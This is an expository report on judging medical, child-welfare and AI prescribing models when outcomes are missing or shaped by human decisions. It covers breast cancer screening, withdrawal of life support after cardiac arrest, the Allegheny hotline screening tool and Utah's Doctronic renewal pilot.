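Outside knowledge can also limit what a model assumes about untested people. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) tests this approach on breast cancer, using data on 54,746 women aged 45 or under from UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer.

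Their model has one equation for risk and another for testing, much like Heckman's. Let X stand for the recorded facts and Z for relevant facts that the data leave out. A woman's risk score is

r = βX + Z

and her chance of having a mammogram rises with

αr + δX

α measures how closely testing follows risk, and δ measures how much recorded facts affect testing for reasons other than risk. The model allows for private information because r includes Z. But many combinations of these numbers can fit the data about equally well, so the researchers add two constraints.

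The first constraint uses the known rate of the disease. National statistics suggested that about 2% of women this age would develop breast cancer during the period. Of the women in the group, 51% were tested, and 3% of those had cancer, which is about 1.5% of the whole group. The remaining 0.5% must be among the untested 49%, so those women have a risk of about 1%. This determines their average risk but doesn't identify which of them have cancer.

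The second constraint assumes that some facts affect testing only through risk. The researchers set δ to zero for height, earlier biopsies and age at first period. If women who have had a biopsy get more mammograms, for example, the model must attribute this to their higher risk of cancer. Rambachan's test of bail judges needed a similar assumption. The researchers didn't apply this rule to age, because the UK invites all women aged 50 to 70 for screening and some participants turned 50 during the study. They also exempted race, deprivation and genetic risk, which might affect access to testing or be unknown to the doctor.

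Without the constraint on the disease rate, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age before 45, when it actually keeps rising. Younger women rarely have mammograms unless something is wrong, so those who do are at unusually high risk. The constraint removed the false pattern by keeping the model from estimating that large numbers of untested younger women had cancer.

The researchers checked the model on untested women who came back for a later visit. In the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% had a cancer diagnosis by then, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of standard breast cancer models. Women with higher model estimates of unrecorded risk were about twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had deliberately withheld from the model.

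These results are encouraging, though the women who returned may not be typical of all untested women. The method also depends on an accurate disease rate. If the true rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same arithmetic would raise the estimated risk of untested women from about 1% to 2%. Balachandar and colleagues point out that the model can accept a range when the rate is only roughly known.

The method would be harder to use in emergency departments, because setting a precise constraint requires knowing what share of a particular hospital's emergency patients have a new blockage, and national heart disease statistics don't provide that. Still, even a rough limit on the number of blockages would have been enough to show that the 2,738 extra cases in the heart attack study were implausible.

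## Prognosis after cardiac arrest, where the decision shapes the outcome

Researchers could follow the emergency patients whom doctors didn't test and count later heart attacks. Follow-up can't help in the same way with the decision to withdraw life support after cardiac arrest, one of the hardest in intensive care. After doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient often remains in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. Doctors then estimate whether the patient will ever wake up. If they see almost no chance, they and the family usually decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

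A death without life support doesn't answer the question of whether the patient would have recovered with it. The data still seem complete because the hospital records the death.

In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe a 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose doctors and family withdraw treatment after tests suggest severe brain damage. The researchers consider this decision reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody can learn from the mistake. They call such a prognosis a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a prediction that makes itself come true.

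### A death that confirms the prediction

Suppose a model marks 100 comatose patients as hopeless, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them. All 100 die, so the model's measured accuracy for these patients is 100%. The records would be the same even if 15 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, which would make the model's true accuracy 85%.

Suppose a better model correctly identifies those 15 patients as likely to recover. It scores only 85% on the same records, because it disagrees with the doctors about these patients, all of whom died. The worse model scores higher on both agreement with the doctors and realized outcomes, because the doctors' decision produced both.

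When a judge detains 100 people, the data are visibly missing 100 outcomes, and an evaluator can calculate how much those missing outcomes matter. After cardiac arrest, the evaluator first has to realize that the recorded deaths don't show whether those patients would have recovered with continued treatment. The problem resembles recording untested patients as healthy, except that the death records are accurate.

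A model can also seem to improve because it has done harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast tumors grow, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors because they tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

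In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones survive six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. After the change, 60 and 20 survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. Comparing predicted with actual survival would show that something had changed, since the model predicted that 40% of the second group would survive and only 20% did. But if the hospital retrained the model, the new prediction of 20% would match the outcomes exactly and seem to justify withholding treatment.

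Even randomized trials can have this problem. If a new treatment makes patients slower to wake, for example, doctors may withdraw life support from more of them, and the treatment will appear to have killed them. According to *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, a review of research on this bias, most randomized trials in cardiac arrest don't systematically report how doctors decided to withdraw support.

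### Asking experts what would have happened

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, tried to evaluate models without assuming that every patient who died had been beyond recovery. They used records of patients treated at a US medical center after cardiac arrest between January 2010 and July 2022. Of the 3,719 patients, they excluded 726 who were awake on arrival, 337 who died after doctors withdrew support for reasons unrelated to the brain, 154 whose arrest resulted from an injury or a brain condition, and 5 children, which left 2,497.

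They classed 1,068 cases as *certain* because hospital staff had seen whether the patient recovered. Of these patients, 726 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, though some depended on others. The other 342 either left the hospital unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death.

The remaining 1,429 cases were *uncertain*. Doctors withdrew support from 867 of these patients, and the other 562 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. These 562 deaths were counted as uncertain because doctors might have withheld some treatments, such as dialysis. If any of these patients did get full treatment, their deaths were genuine outcomes, and the uncertain group is larger than necessary.

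The expert estimates came from *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 38 specialists from several countries reviewed cases by video in groups of three or four. They saw an anonymized summary, the original brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and could ask for more details from the patient's records. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from no chance to more than 50%.

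In 518 of the uncertain cases, every expert put the chance at 1% or less, a threshold that doctors often use when considering withdrawal. In 225 cases, every expert put it above 1%, and in the other 686 they disagreed about whether it was above 1%. Elmer and colleagues report that at least one expert estimated 10% or more in only 14% of the uncertain cases.

These estimates are useful because the bounds without them are wide. In the slightly smaller group that Elmer and colleagues analyzed, 26% of patients had a good outcome. The figure would have been 86% if every patient whose potential for recovery was uncertain had recovered.

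### How the estimates entered training and testing

Shen and colleagues converted each expert's range to a number, usually its upper end, and averaged the numbers for each patient. If three experts chose "up to 1%," "1% to 5%" and "5% to 10%," the patient's reference value was 5.3%.

They then trained a neural network to predict recovery from early facts such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. Training minimized the following penalty:

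penalty on certain cases + λ × average of (prediction − expert average)² on uncertain cases

With λ at zero, the network learns only from cases whose outcomes are certain. Raising λ pulls its predictions for patients with uncertain outcomes toward the experts' estimates. A second setting gave observed poor outcomes up to 32 times their normal weight. The researchers tried 42 combinations of the two settings and also trained standard models such as XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees.

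They tested the certain and uncertain cases separately, always on patients left out of the model's training. For the certain cases, they compared predictions with actual outcomes, using AUROC and the Brier score (mean squared error). For the uncertain cases, they measured the average distance between the prediction and the experts' average.

| Model | AUROC, certain cases | Squared error, certain cases | Distance from experts, uncertain cases |
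|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| XGBoost, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 40.5 points |
| XGBoost, with expert averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16.4 points |
| Neural network, moderate pull toward experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
| Neural network, strong pull toward experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The models' order by squared error is the reverse of their order by distance from the experts. AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients, hardly differs between the models. Halving every prediction would leave AUROC unchanged but could move many patients below the threshold for withdrawing support.

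The models trained only on certain cases probably predicted far too high a chance of recovery for the uncertain ones. Of the patients they were trained on, 68% recovered, while most of the experts' ratings for uncertain patients were 1% or less. The network pulled most strongly toward the experts' ratings gave predictions that were too low for the certain cases. Its squared error on those cases was almost twice the 0.218 it would have had by giving every patient a 68% chance.

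Neither column shows which model would be best for a new patient, since nobody knows in advance which group that patient will be in. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded facts. Forty are certain cases, and 20 of them recovered. The other 60 are uncertain, and the experts give them an average 5% chance of recovery, or 3 expected recoveries. If the experts are right, a new patient with these facts has a 23% chance of recovery. A model that predicts 23% will look too pessimistic on the certain cases and too optimistic on the uncertain ones.

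Scoring a model by its distance from the experts' estimates can also favor a model that predicts no chance of recovery for anyone. Suppose the experts give nine patients a 1% chance and a tenth patient 30%. A model that predicts zero for all ten is off by 3.9 percentage points on average. One that predicts the experts' average of 3.9% for each patient is off by 5.2 points.

Something like this may have happened in the study. Shen and colleagues also trained models on the assumption that every uncertain patient had no chance of recovery, in effect assuming that doctors were always right to withdraw support. The XGBoost model trained this way was 14.0 points from the experts on average, closer than the one trained on the experts' own averages, which was 16.4 points away. The same was true of the two other standard model types they tried. Closeness to the experts therefore doesn't show that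 a model can find the patients whom doctors gave up on too soon.

### Ten labels for the same patients

The choice of label can change the prediction for an individual patient. An earlier paper, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025), used data from a single US medical center to compare ten ways of handling patients who died after life support was withdrawn. These included leaving them out, assuming they had no chance, copying the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on support, and using the most optimistic expert's estimate. On patients with known outcomes, all ten models had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.93.

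The models' predictions differed widely for patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. The model that assumed withdrawal was always correct gave 52% of these patients a 1% or lower chance of recovery, while the model that used the most optimistic expert's judgments gave 0.6% of them a chance that low. For about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models disagreed less about patients with known outcomes, so ordinary variation between models doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement.

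*Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) treats waking up, withdrawal of treatment and death from other causes as competing outcomes, where any one prevents the others, so it doesn't give these patients a recovery label. This separates the doctors' decision from the disease, but it can't by itself show who would have woken if treatment had continued.

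### How far to trust the experts

The experts' estimates are human judgments, like the decisions they are supposed to check, but they have some advantages. The experts made them away from the bedside, with no decision depending on the answer, and at least three of them rated each case. They gave probabilities instead of a yes or no and stated how confident they were.

To check the ratings, Elmer and colleagues showed experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical rating did not change. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median rating for these patients was the highest possible, and no expert rated any of them below the 25% to 50% range.

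The second check shows that experts can recognize clear recoveries, but it's much less informative about the patients who matter most. Those 30 patients had stayed on support, and the experts saw information up to discharge, which may have included signs of improvement. The check can't show whether patients whom experts gave a 1% chance really had a 1% chance.

The experts could also share the treating doctors' mistakes. They knew that the uncertain patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in a field where doctors rarely find out whether a withdrawal was wrong. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave slightly lower estimates than the others, perhaps because of local habits or better knowledge of how the hospital treated patients. As with the New York judges, averaging the experts' ratings would not remove errors they share, so their agreement is limited evidence that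 they are right.

An expert who reviews an early withdrawal of life support can't know whether the patient would have started to improve the next day. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

### Where doctors rarely withdraw support

Better evidence comes from places where doctors keep treating patients with a poor prognosis. In a Korean registry, doctors withdrew life support from only 12 of 1,373 patients. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used this registry to test European guidelines. Under those guidelines, doctors consider a poor outcome likely if an unconscious patient has at least two warning signs, such as absent eye reflexes or severe damage on a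 brain scan.

Of 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, 108 were independent in daily life six months later. The guidelines had not predicted a poor outcome for any of them, although with so few recoveries the true error rate could still be about 3%. But the guidelines identified only about 60% of the patients who did badly, and the warning signs were inconclusive for the rest.

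*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared patients from two international trials with patients from the Korean registry and an Italian study where withdrawal was also rare. In the trials, doctors had withdrawn support from 497 patients more than three days after the arrest. The researchers matched patients on the number of warning signs and estimated likelihood of withdrawal.

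Among patients with two or more warning signs, nobody in any group had a good outcome at six months, though 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability. Across all matched pairs, including those with fewer signs, 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian ones recovered well. At most one patient recovered well after doctors withdrew life support.

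Some of that gap may reflect the trial doctors' private information. The researchers also found Korean matches for only 60% of the withdrawn patients and Italian matches for 33%.

When the researchers matched all eligible patients, not just those whose support doctors withdrew, about 31% to 32% recovered well whether or not doctors commonly withdrew support. These similar rates do not establish that withdrawal causes few deaths. If a fifth of the 497 would have recovered if doctors had continued support, that would be about 100 people, or less than 4% of the 2,768 eligible trial patients. Differences between countries could easily hide an effect of that size.

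Waiting also makes the warning signs more reliable. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. In the first week, 15 patients had two or more warning signs, and one of them later recovered well. By the second week, that patient no longer had any. None of the 16 patients with two or more signs at that point had a good outcome a year later.

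With only 16 patients, there would be a 19% chance of seeing no recoveries even if one in ten such patients could recover. Goetze and colleagues had to exclude another 39 patients because doctors withdrew support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered.

This evidence suggests treating deaths after withdrawal differently in model training, depending on the patient's warning signs. If a patient had two or more signs, especially if they persisted into the second week, recording the death as a failure to recover is probably right. If the patient had one sign or none, recording it that way could teach the model to repeat a mistake. Korean and Italian patients could also provide a harder test of the expert panel. Experts could rate those patients from their first few days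 of records, without knowing their outcomes, and researchers could then check how many of those given a 1% chance woke up.

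## Child welfare hotlines: when to learn from human decisions

The evidence on coma patients supports learning from doctors' decisions in some cases. Child welfare researchers have proposed a more general rule, under which a model learns from experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree and from recorded outcomes everywhere else.

The researchers worked with the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. After each call, or *referral*, a screener decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. From August 2016, screeners also saw a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records of welfare, criminal justice and behavioral health. One of its two models predicts whether officials will remove the child from home, which is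 called *placement*. The other predicts whether someone will call the hotline about the child again.

### The case for using screeners' decisions

Foster care placement is only part of what screeners try to prevent. A child can go hungry or be beaten without entering foster care, because nobody finds out or because the family gets help in time. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that screeners weigh a wider range of harms than placement, so their confident decisions may reflect some harms missing from the outcome data. Omitted payoffs, an objection to grading bail judges on missed court dates alone, are also a reason to learn from screeners' decisions here.

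Human decisions also cover cases that have no outcomes. The researchers know whether placement followed a referral only if the screener sent someone to investigate. As in lending, reweighting can't help if screeners never investigate certain kinds of families. In the paper's bail example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so a model trained on released defendants would have to estimate their risk from people accused of other things. Recording them as high-risk because judges always detain them is crude, but probably better than that estimate.

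The paper also argues that screeners may stop trusting a tool that contradicts them in cases they find obvious. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the screeners are right, and a model that always matches the decisions of confident screeners can't correct their mistakes.

### Building the combined label

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a full method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Let X be the recorded facts about a referral, with D = 1 if the screener sends someone to investigate and Y = 1 if placement follows.

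The method begins with a model that predicts D from X. No labels are missing at this step, because the county records a decision for every referral. When the predicted chance of an investigation is close to 0% or 100%, screeners seem to agree about that type of referral.

A confident prediction can also come from a single person's habits. Suppose one screener takes every call from one hospital and always orders an investigation. The model will predict investigations for that hospital's calls with near certainty, even if other screeners would have decided against investigating half of them. Only one screener handles each call, so the researchers can't compare two screeners' decisions on the same call to see whether they agree.

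They use *influence functions* instead, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one training case counted slightly more. For a prediction p(x) and a training case z, the standard formula is

influence of z on p(x) = −∇p(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which changing the model's settings increases its error on case z, H describes how the total error curves as those settings change, and ∇p(x) converts a change in the settings into a change in the prediction. A screener's total effect on the prediction is the sum of the influences of all the cases that screener decided. If several screeners push the prediction in the same direction, the agreement is probably real, but the researchers don't count it as agreement if nearly all the influence comes from one person.

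They then assign the labels and train a final model on them:

- if screeners consistently agree about referrals like this one, the label is D;
- if they don't, the label is Y where an outcome is known.

An invented set of 1,000 referrals shows what this changes. The last two columns give the average label a model would learn from.

| Type of referral | Screened in | Placements among those screened in | Outcomes only | Combined label |
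|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with many earlier reports | 196 | 49 | 25% | 98% |
| 500 with a few earlier reports | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 with no earlier reports | 6 | 2 | 33% | 2% |

A model trained on outcomes alone ranks the families with no earlier reports as the riskiest. Screeners investigated only six of these families, presumably because those six calls were alarming, and a model whose only input is X will apply their 33% rate to the other 294. A model trained on the combined label ranks the families with no earlier reports as the least risky.

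The combined label also changes what the score means. The first group scores 98%, but the chance of placement was 25% among the families investigated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* calls the result a hybrid target. The hybrid can rank families usefully, but it is not the probability of any particular event. It also jumps at the cutoff for agreement. If the cutoff is 95%, a type of referral that screeners investigate 96% of the time gets an average label of 96%, while one they investigate 94% of the time might get 25%.

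### Results in simulations and on the hotline

The 2018 paper tested an early form of the method that used human labels only for referrals that screeners were almost certain to screen out. Its data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014, with more than 800 variables for each referral. In one test, the researchers replaced the real labels with partly artificial ones. They counted every referral with at most a 90% predicted chance of investigation as screened out and safe, so the simulated screeners were right whenever they screened out a referral.

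A model trained only on investigated families did badly on the families that these screeners had confidently and correctly turned away. Adding the human labels fixed this. Tests on investigated families alone did not reveal the problem, just as Monedo's accepted loans were a poor guide to how well its models would rank all applicants. But the simulation assumed that confident screen-outs were correct, so it shows only that the method can pass on expert knowledge where it exists.

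With the real labels, the human decisions made almost no difference. Few referrals had a predicted chance of investigation below the 5% cutoff, and the ordinary placement model already gave those few a fairly low risk. Screeners' decisions to investigate were predictable with high confidence much more often than their decisions not to.

The later method also uses those decisions, which goes further than filling in missing outcomes because the county usually knows whether placement followed an investigation. If screeners consistently investigate a type of family, the method labels a child from such a family as high-risk even when the record shows no placement. This makes sense only if the screeners recognized some danger that placement doesn't capture.

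The tests in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* give some support for this. In clinical simulations and on real child welfare data, combining the two kinds of label gave better predictions than using either alone.

The method fails, however, if experts agree because they share a bias, a risk that the 2018 paper left for future work. The influence check can't prevent this because it can't distinguish shared bias from shared knowledge. In both cases, many experts influence the prediction and push it in the same direction. Pooling their decisions would remove individual inconsistency, as it did for the New York bail judges, but the model would still learn their shared bias.

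In the invented example, suppose the 300 families with no earlier reports live in a wealthy suburb where neighbors rarely call the hotline and screeners find abuse hard to believe. The records would look the same as if the 294 families the screeners turned away were safe. The combined label of 2% would then understate the danger, and the 33% from outcomes alone might be closer to the truth.

### Which problems the human labels fix

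Placement can be a poor target for a model for several reasons, and human labels help with only some of them. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates these reasons with diagrams of how the decision, the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters affect one another.

| Problem | Example from the hotline | Do human labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A neglected child never enters foster care | Yes, if screeners consistently recognize the neglect |
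| Effects of the decision | An investigation brings help that prevents a placement | Partly, by accident |
| Selective labels | Nobody investigates, so the outcome is unknown | Only where screeners agree and are right |
| Unrecorded causes | A caller describes something that isn't in county records | No |

Guerdan and colleagues say the combined label reduces measurement error and *selection bias*, provided that expert consistency is a sign of correctness. Selection bias arises when past decisions leave some kinds of people over- or under-represented in the outcome data.

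They don't claim that it accounts for the effects of the decision, which may matter a great deal for a hotline. Suppose 40 of 100 families would have had a child placed in foster care without help, but services following an investigation prevent 25 of those placements. The records then show a placement rate of 15%. A model trained on them will rank these families as lower risk than a group whose rate is 20% whatever the county does. If the hotline stops investigating the first group, that group's rate will rise to 40%. The radiotherapy example had the same problem, because the model didn't account for who would benefit.

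If screeners always investigate the first group, the combined label marks it as high-risk and happens to avoid this mistake. But the label doesn't estimate what would have happened without an investigation. It would be just as high for families whom screeners routinely investigate even when the investigation doesn't help them.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* concludes that its method neither solves the problem of unrecorded causes nor makes it worse. When unrecorded facts from the call lead screeners to treat similar-looking referrals differently, the model doesn't count those decisions as consistent and so doesn't learn from them. That reasoning holds only for facts that change the decision. If every screener overlooks an unrecorded danger, they will still agree, and the model will learn that the family is safe.

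Guerdan and colleagues also describe the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment for identifying what concerns would remain if a model could predict its proxy perfectly. A model that predicted placement perfectly would still miss neglected children who never enter care. It would also reproduce any unfairness in how officials decide which children to remove, since placement is itself a human decision. The choice between decisions and outcomes is less clear-cut for a hotline than for a lender, because one official's decision often serves as the outcome for checking another's.

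### When the tool showed the wrong scores

A technical fault in the screening tool let researchers study what screeners do when a score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared screening decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

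The tool gave each referral a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement reached 18, the tool flagged the referral as a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down. The fault caused some database queries to return zero for facts such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw. Most scores were right or nearly right.

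Screeners investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool flagged as mandatory and overrode the other 34%. When the flag was wrong, they overrode 43%. The 34% includes the wrong flags, so the override rate for correct ones must have been somewhat lower.

Scores that were too low had a clearer effect. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. For scores that were too high, the investigation rate was noticeably lower only when the displayed score was in the top range.

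The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among the investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores received services, compared with 15% of the rest. But another county employee decides whether to offer services, and may have relied on the same family history. Nobody made that decision for the families that screeners turned away.

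Screeners could have produced this pattern without spotting the errors. A screener who ignored the score and read the family's file would have produced it. So would one who listened only to the caller, if callers tend to report worse things about families with worse records.

The study therefore can't show whether screeners had private information, meaning useful information beyond the county records. They clearly relied on something besides the displayed score, but they could see the correct records throughout, so much of what they used may have been recorded facts missing from the faulty score. Testing for private information would require comparing families whose records and correct scores were alike, and checking whether the ones that screeners worried about turned out to be in more danger.

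The fault also didn't affect families at random. Replacing a fact with zero can change a score only if the family had something on record, so families with badly underestimated scores probably had longer histories than most. Those histories may explain why, among referrals that should have had the mandatory flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, an increase that the researchers attribute to the tool. If displaying the right score caused that increase, screeners should have investigated a smaller share of the families with wrong scores, unless they were already more likely to investigate those families for other reasons.

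These screeners had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would rely on it more. Even for experienced staff, the increase to 71% means later decisions partly reflect the tool, as they did in Dane County. Some of the apparent agreement among experts would therefore come from the earlier model and from the extra effort needed to override it.

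### What would justify trusting consistent agreement

Existing records can't show whether screeners are right when they all make the same choice. Contraction and similar methods rely on differences in leniency between decision-makers, so they can't check the human labels in those cases.

A county would first need to show that the agreement reflects independent judgment. It could ask several screeners to rate the same recorded calls without seeing the tool's score or one another's answers. It should also leave out decisions that a law or a shortage of investigators forced on everyone. For example, judges in a state that forbids releasing murder defendants will all detain them, so their agreement isn't evidence of how risky the defendants are.

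The county would need outcomes for the families that screeners agree to turn away. Suppose there are 10,000 such referrals and the county investigates 300 of them at random. If it finds 3 children in serious danger, the estimated rate is 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%, or 20 to 290 children in all. Labeling the whole group low-risk would then be reasonable, but not if investigators found 30 such children. The sample must also be large enough to compare racial groups and neighborhoods, because a low average can hide a high rate in a group whose danger every screener underestimates.

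Investigations are intrusive, so a county may prefer to start with records that exist whether or not a screener acted, such as hospital records of treated injuries. Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking a model against several such outcomes, and mention that De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with their hotline model. Agreement between outcomes is useful evidence if they come from different sources. Placement, acceptance for services and a confirmed allegation all depend on the judgment of child welfare staff, who may share the screeners' blind spots. Hospital records are more independent, but they will miss much neglect.

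Consistent decisions to investigate are harder to check, since few counties would leave children in apparent danger to see what happened. A low placement rate after those investigations could mean that the screeners were too cautious or that the help worked. The best evidence is probably what investigators found on their first visit, before any services could have changed the family's situation. Reviewers who don't know the family's race or the final decision could use those findings to judge whether the child was in danger. If they found danger in most of the families where no placement followed, the county would have good reason to label those children as high-risk.

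## Language models compared with clinicians in triage, diagnosis and prescribing

Hospitals and health companies have begun to use large language models for tasks that used to need a clinician's judgment. Evaluators judge these models by four standards: what a clinician decided, how an expert panel rates the answer, which diagnosis doctors eventually confirmed, and what happened to the patient. A model can score very well on one standard and make no detectable difference on another. As in the courts, data on agreement with the human decision are the easiest to collect.

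### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, such as treatments for high blood pressure and depression. Patients must already have a prescription from a licensed provider, and the AI can't renew controlled substances or change a treatment. In the pilot's first phase, a physician must authorize every renewal.

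Before the prescription renewal pilot, Doctronic gave regulators a comparison of its AI's treatment plans with physicians' plans in 500 urgent care cases. The plans matched in 99.2% of cases, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that this helped inform the state's decision to go ahead. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an existing drug is still safe and useful.

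Even for the right task, an AI system that agrees with physicians 99.2% of the time can have a serious problem that the score doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 patients request prescription renewals and 100 of the requests are dangerous, perhaps because the patient's kidney function has declined since the last prescription. Physicians spot all 100. The table shows two AI systems that both agree with the physicians in 9,920 cases.

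| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests it holds back (of 9,900) | 79 | 0 |
| Dangerous requests it renews (of 100) | 1 | 80 |
| Agreement score | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The first system causes some needless delays, while the second misses four-fifths of the dangerous cases. A system that renewed everything would score 99.0%. The score doesn't distinguish these systems because it counts both kinds of disagreement equally, and dangerous requests are too rare to affect it much.

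A small test may not include any dangerous cases. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that 500 randomly chosen requests will contain none. Evaluators can write test cases with known dangers, such as two drugs that interact badly, and report the results for those cases separately. Those results would show only how the system handles dangers someone has thought of.

### What the reviewing physicians could see

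According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the pilot's first five months, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

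Doctronic also reports that 97% of its recommended renewals were appropriate. If the first physician questioned a renewal, a second reviewed it, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it. The first physician approved 91 of every 100 recommended renewals, and the second approved about 6 of the other 9.

This rule can only raise the score, because the second physicians reviewed only the 9 renewals that the first had questioned, and approved 6 of them. If the second physicians were as strict as the first, they would also have questioned about 6 of the other 91, since the order of review makes no difference. Requiring two approvals instead of one would therefore lower the score from 97% to about 85%.

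By the same arithmetic, two physicians would agree on about 88 of the 100 renewals. This fits with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. Matching the agreement rate between physicians is a reasonable minimum standard, but it has the same weakness as the 99.2% figure. Two physicians might disagree only about harmless cases, while the AI disagrees with them equally often about dangerous ones.

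A bigger problem is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the physician wouldn't know about it either. In the earlier cases, the worry was that the human had information the model lacked. Here the physician and the AI may lack the same facts, and checking whether they agree can't detect what both missed.

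The patient's existing health record could reveal some of those facts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the record, and the state's slides list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot. An auditor could then sample renewals that the AI and the physician both approved and check them against records that neither had used.

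Doctronic says it can use the referrals that reviewers called overly cautious to tune the system to approve more renewals. This would make the reviewers' decisions a kind of training label. If reviewers are too lenient with a certain drug, the tuned system will be too, and its agreement score will rise. However, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's policy office as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

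Doctronic could test the reviewers' opinion before acting on it. When a physician overrules the AI's referral and renews the drug, the company can find out whether the patient was harmed. If these patients did as well as those whose renewals the AI had recommended, the AI was probably too cautious. But the company can't run this test on patients whose renewals the physicians also refused.

The state has little outcome evidence so far. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. These ratings are somewhat reassuring, but they don't cover cases where the system and the clinicians agreed and were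 both wrong. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

### First prescriptions for acne

Utah's next prescribing pilot goes further by letting an AI treat patients who have no earlier prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that treats acne with a short list of topical drugs. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

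The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months. It says that Utah does not endorse the technology, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

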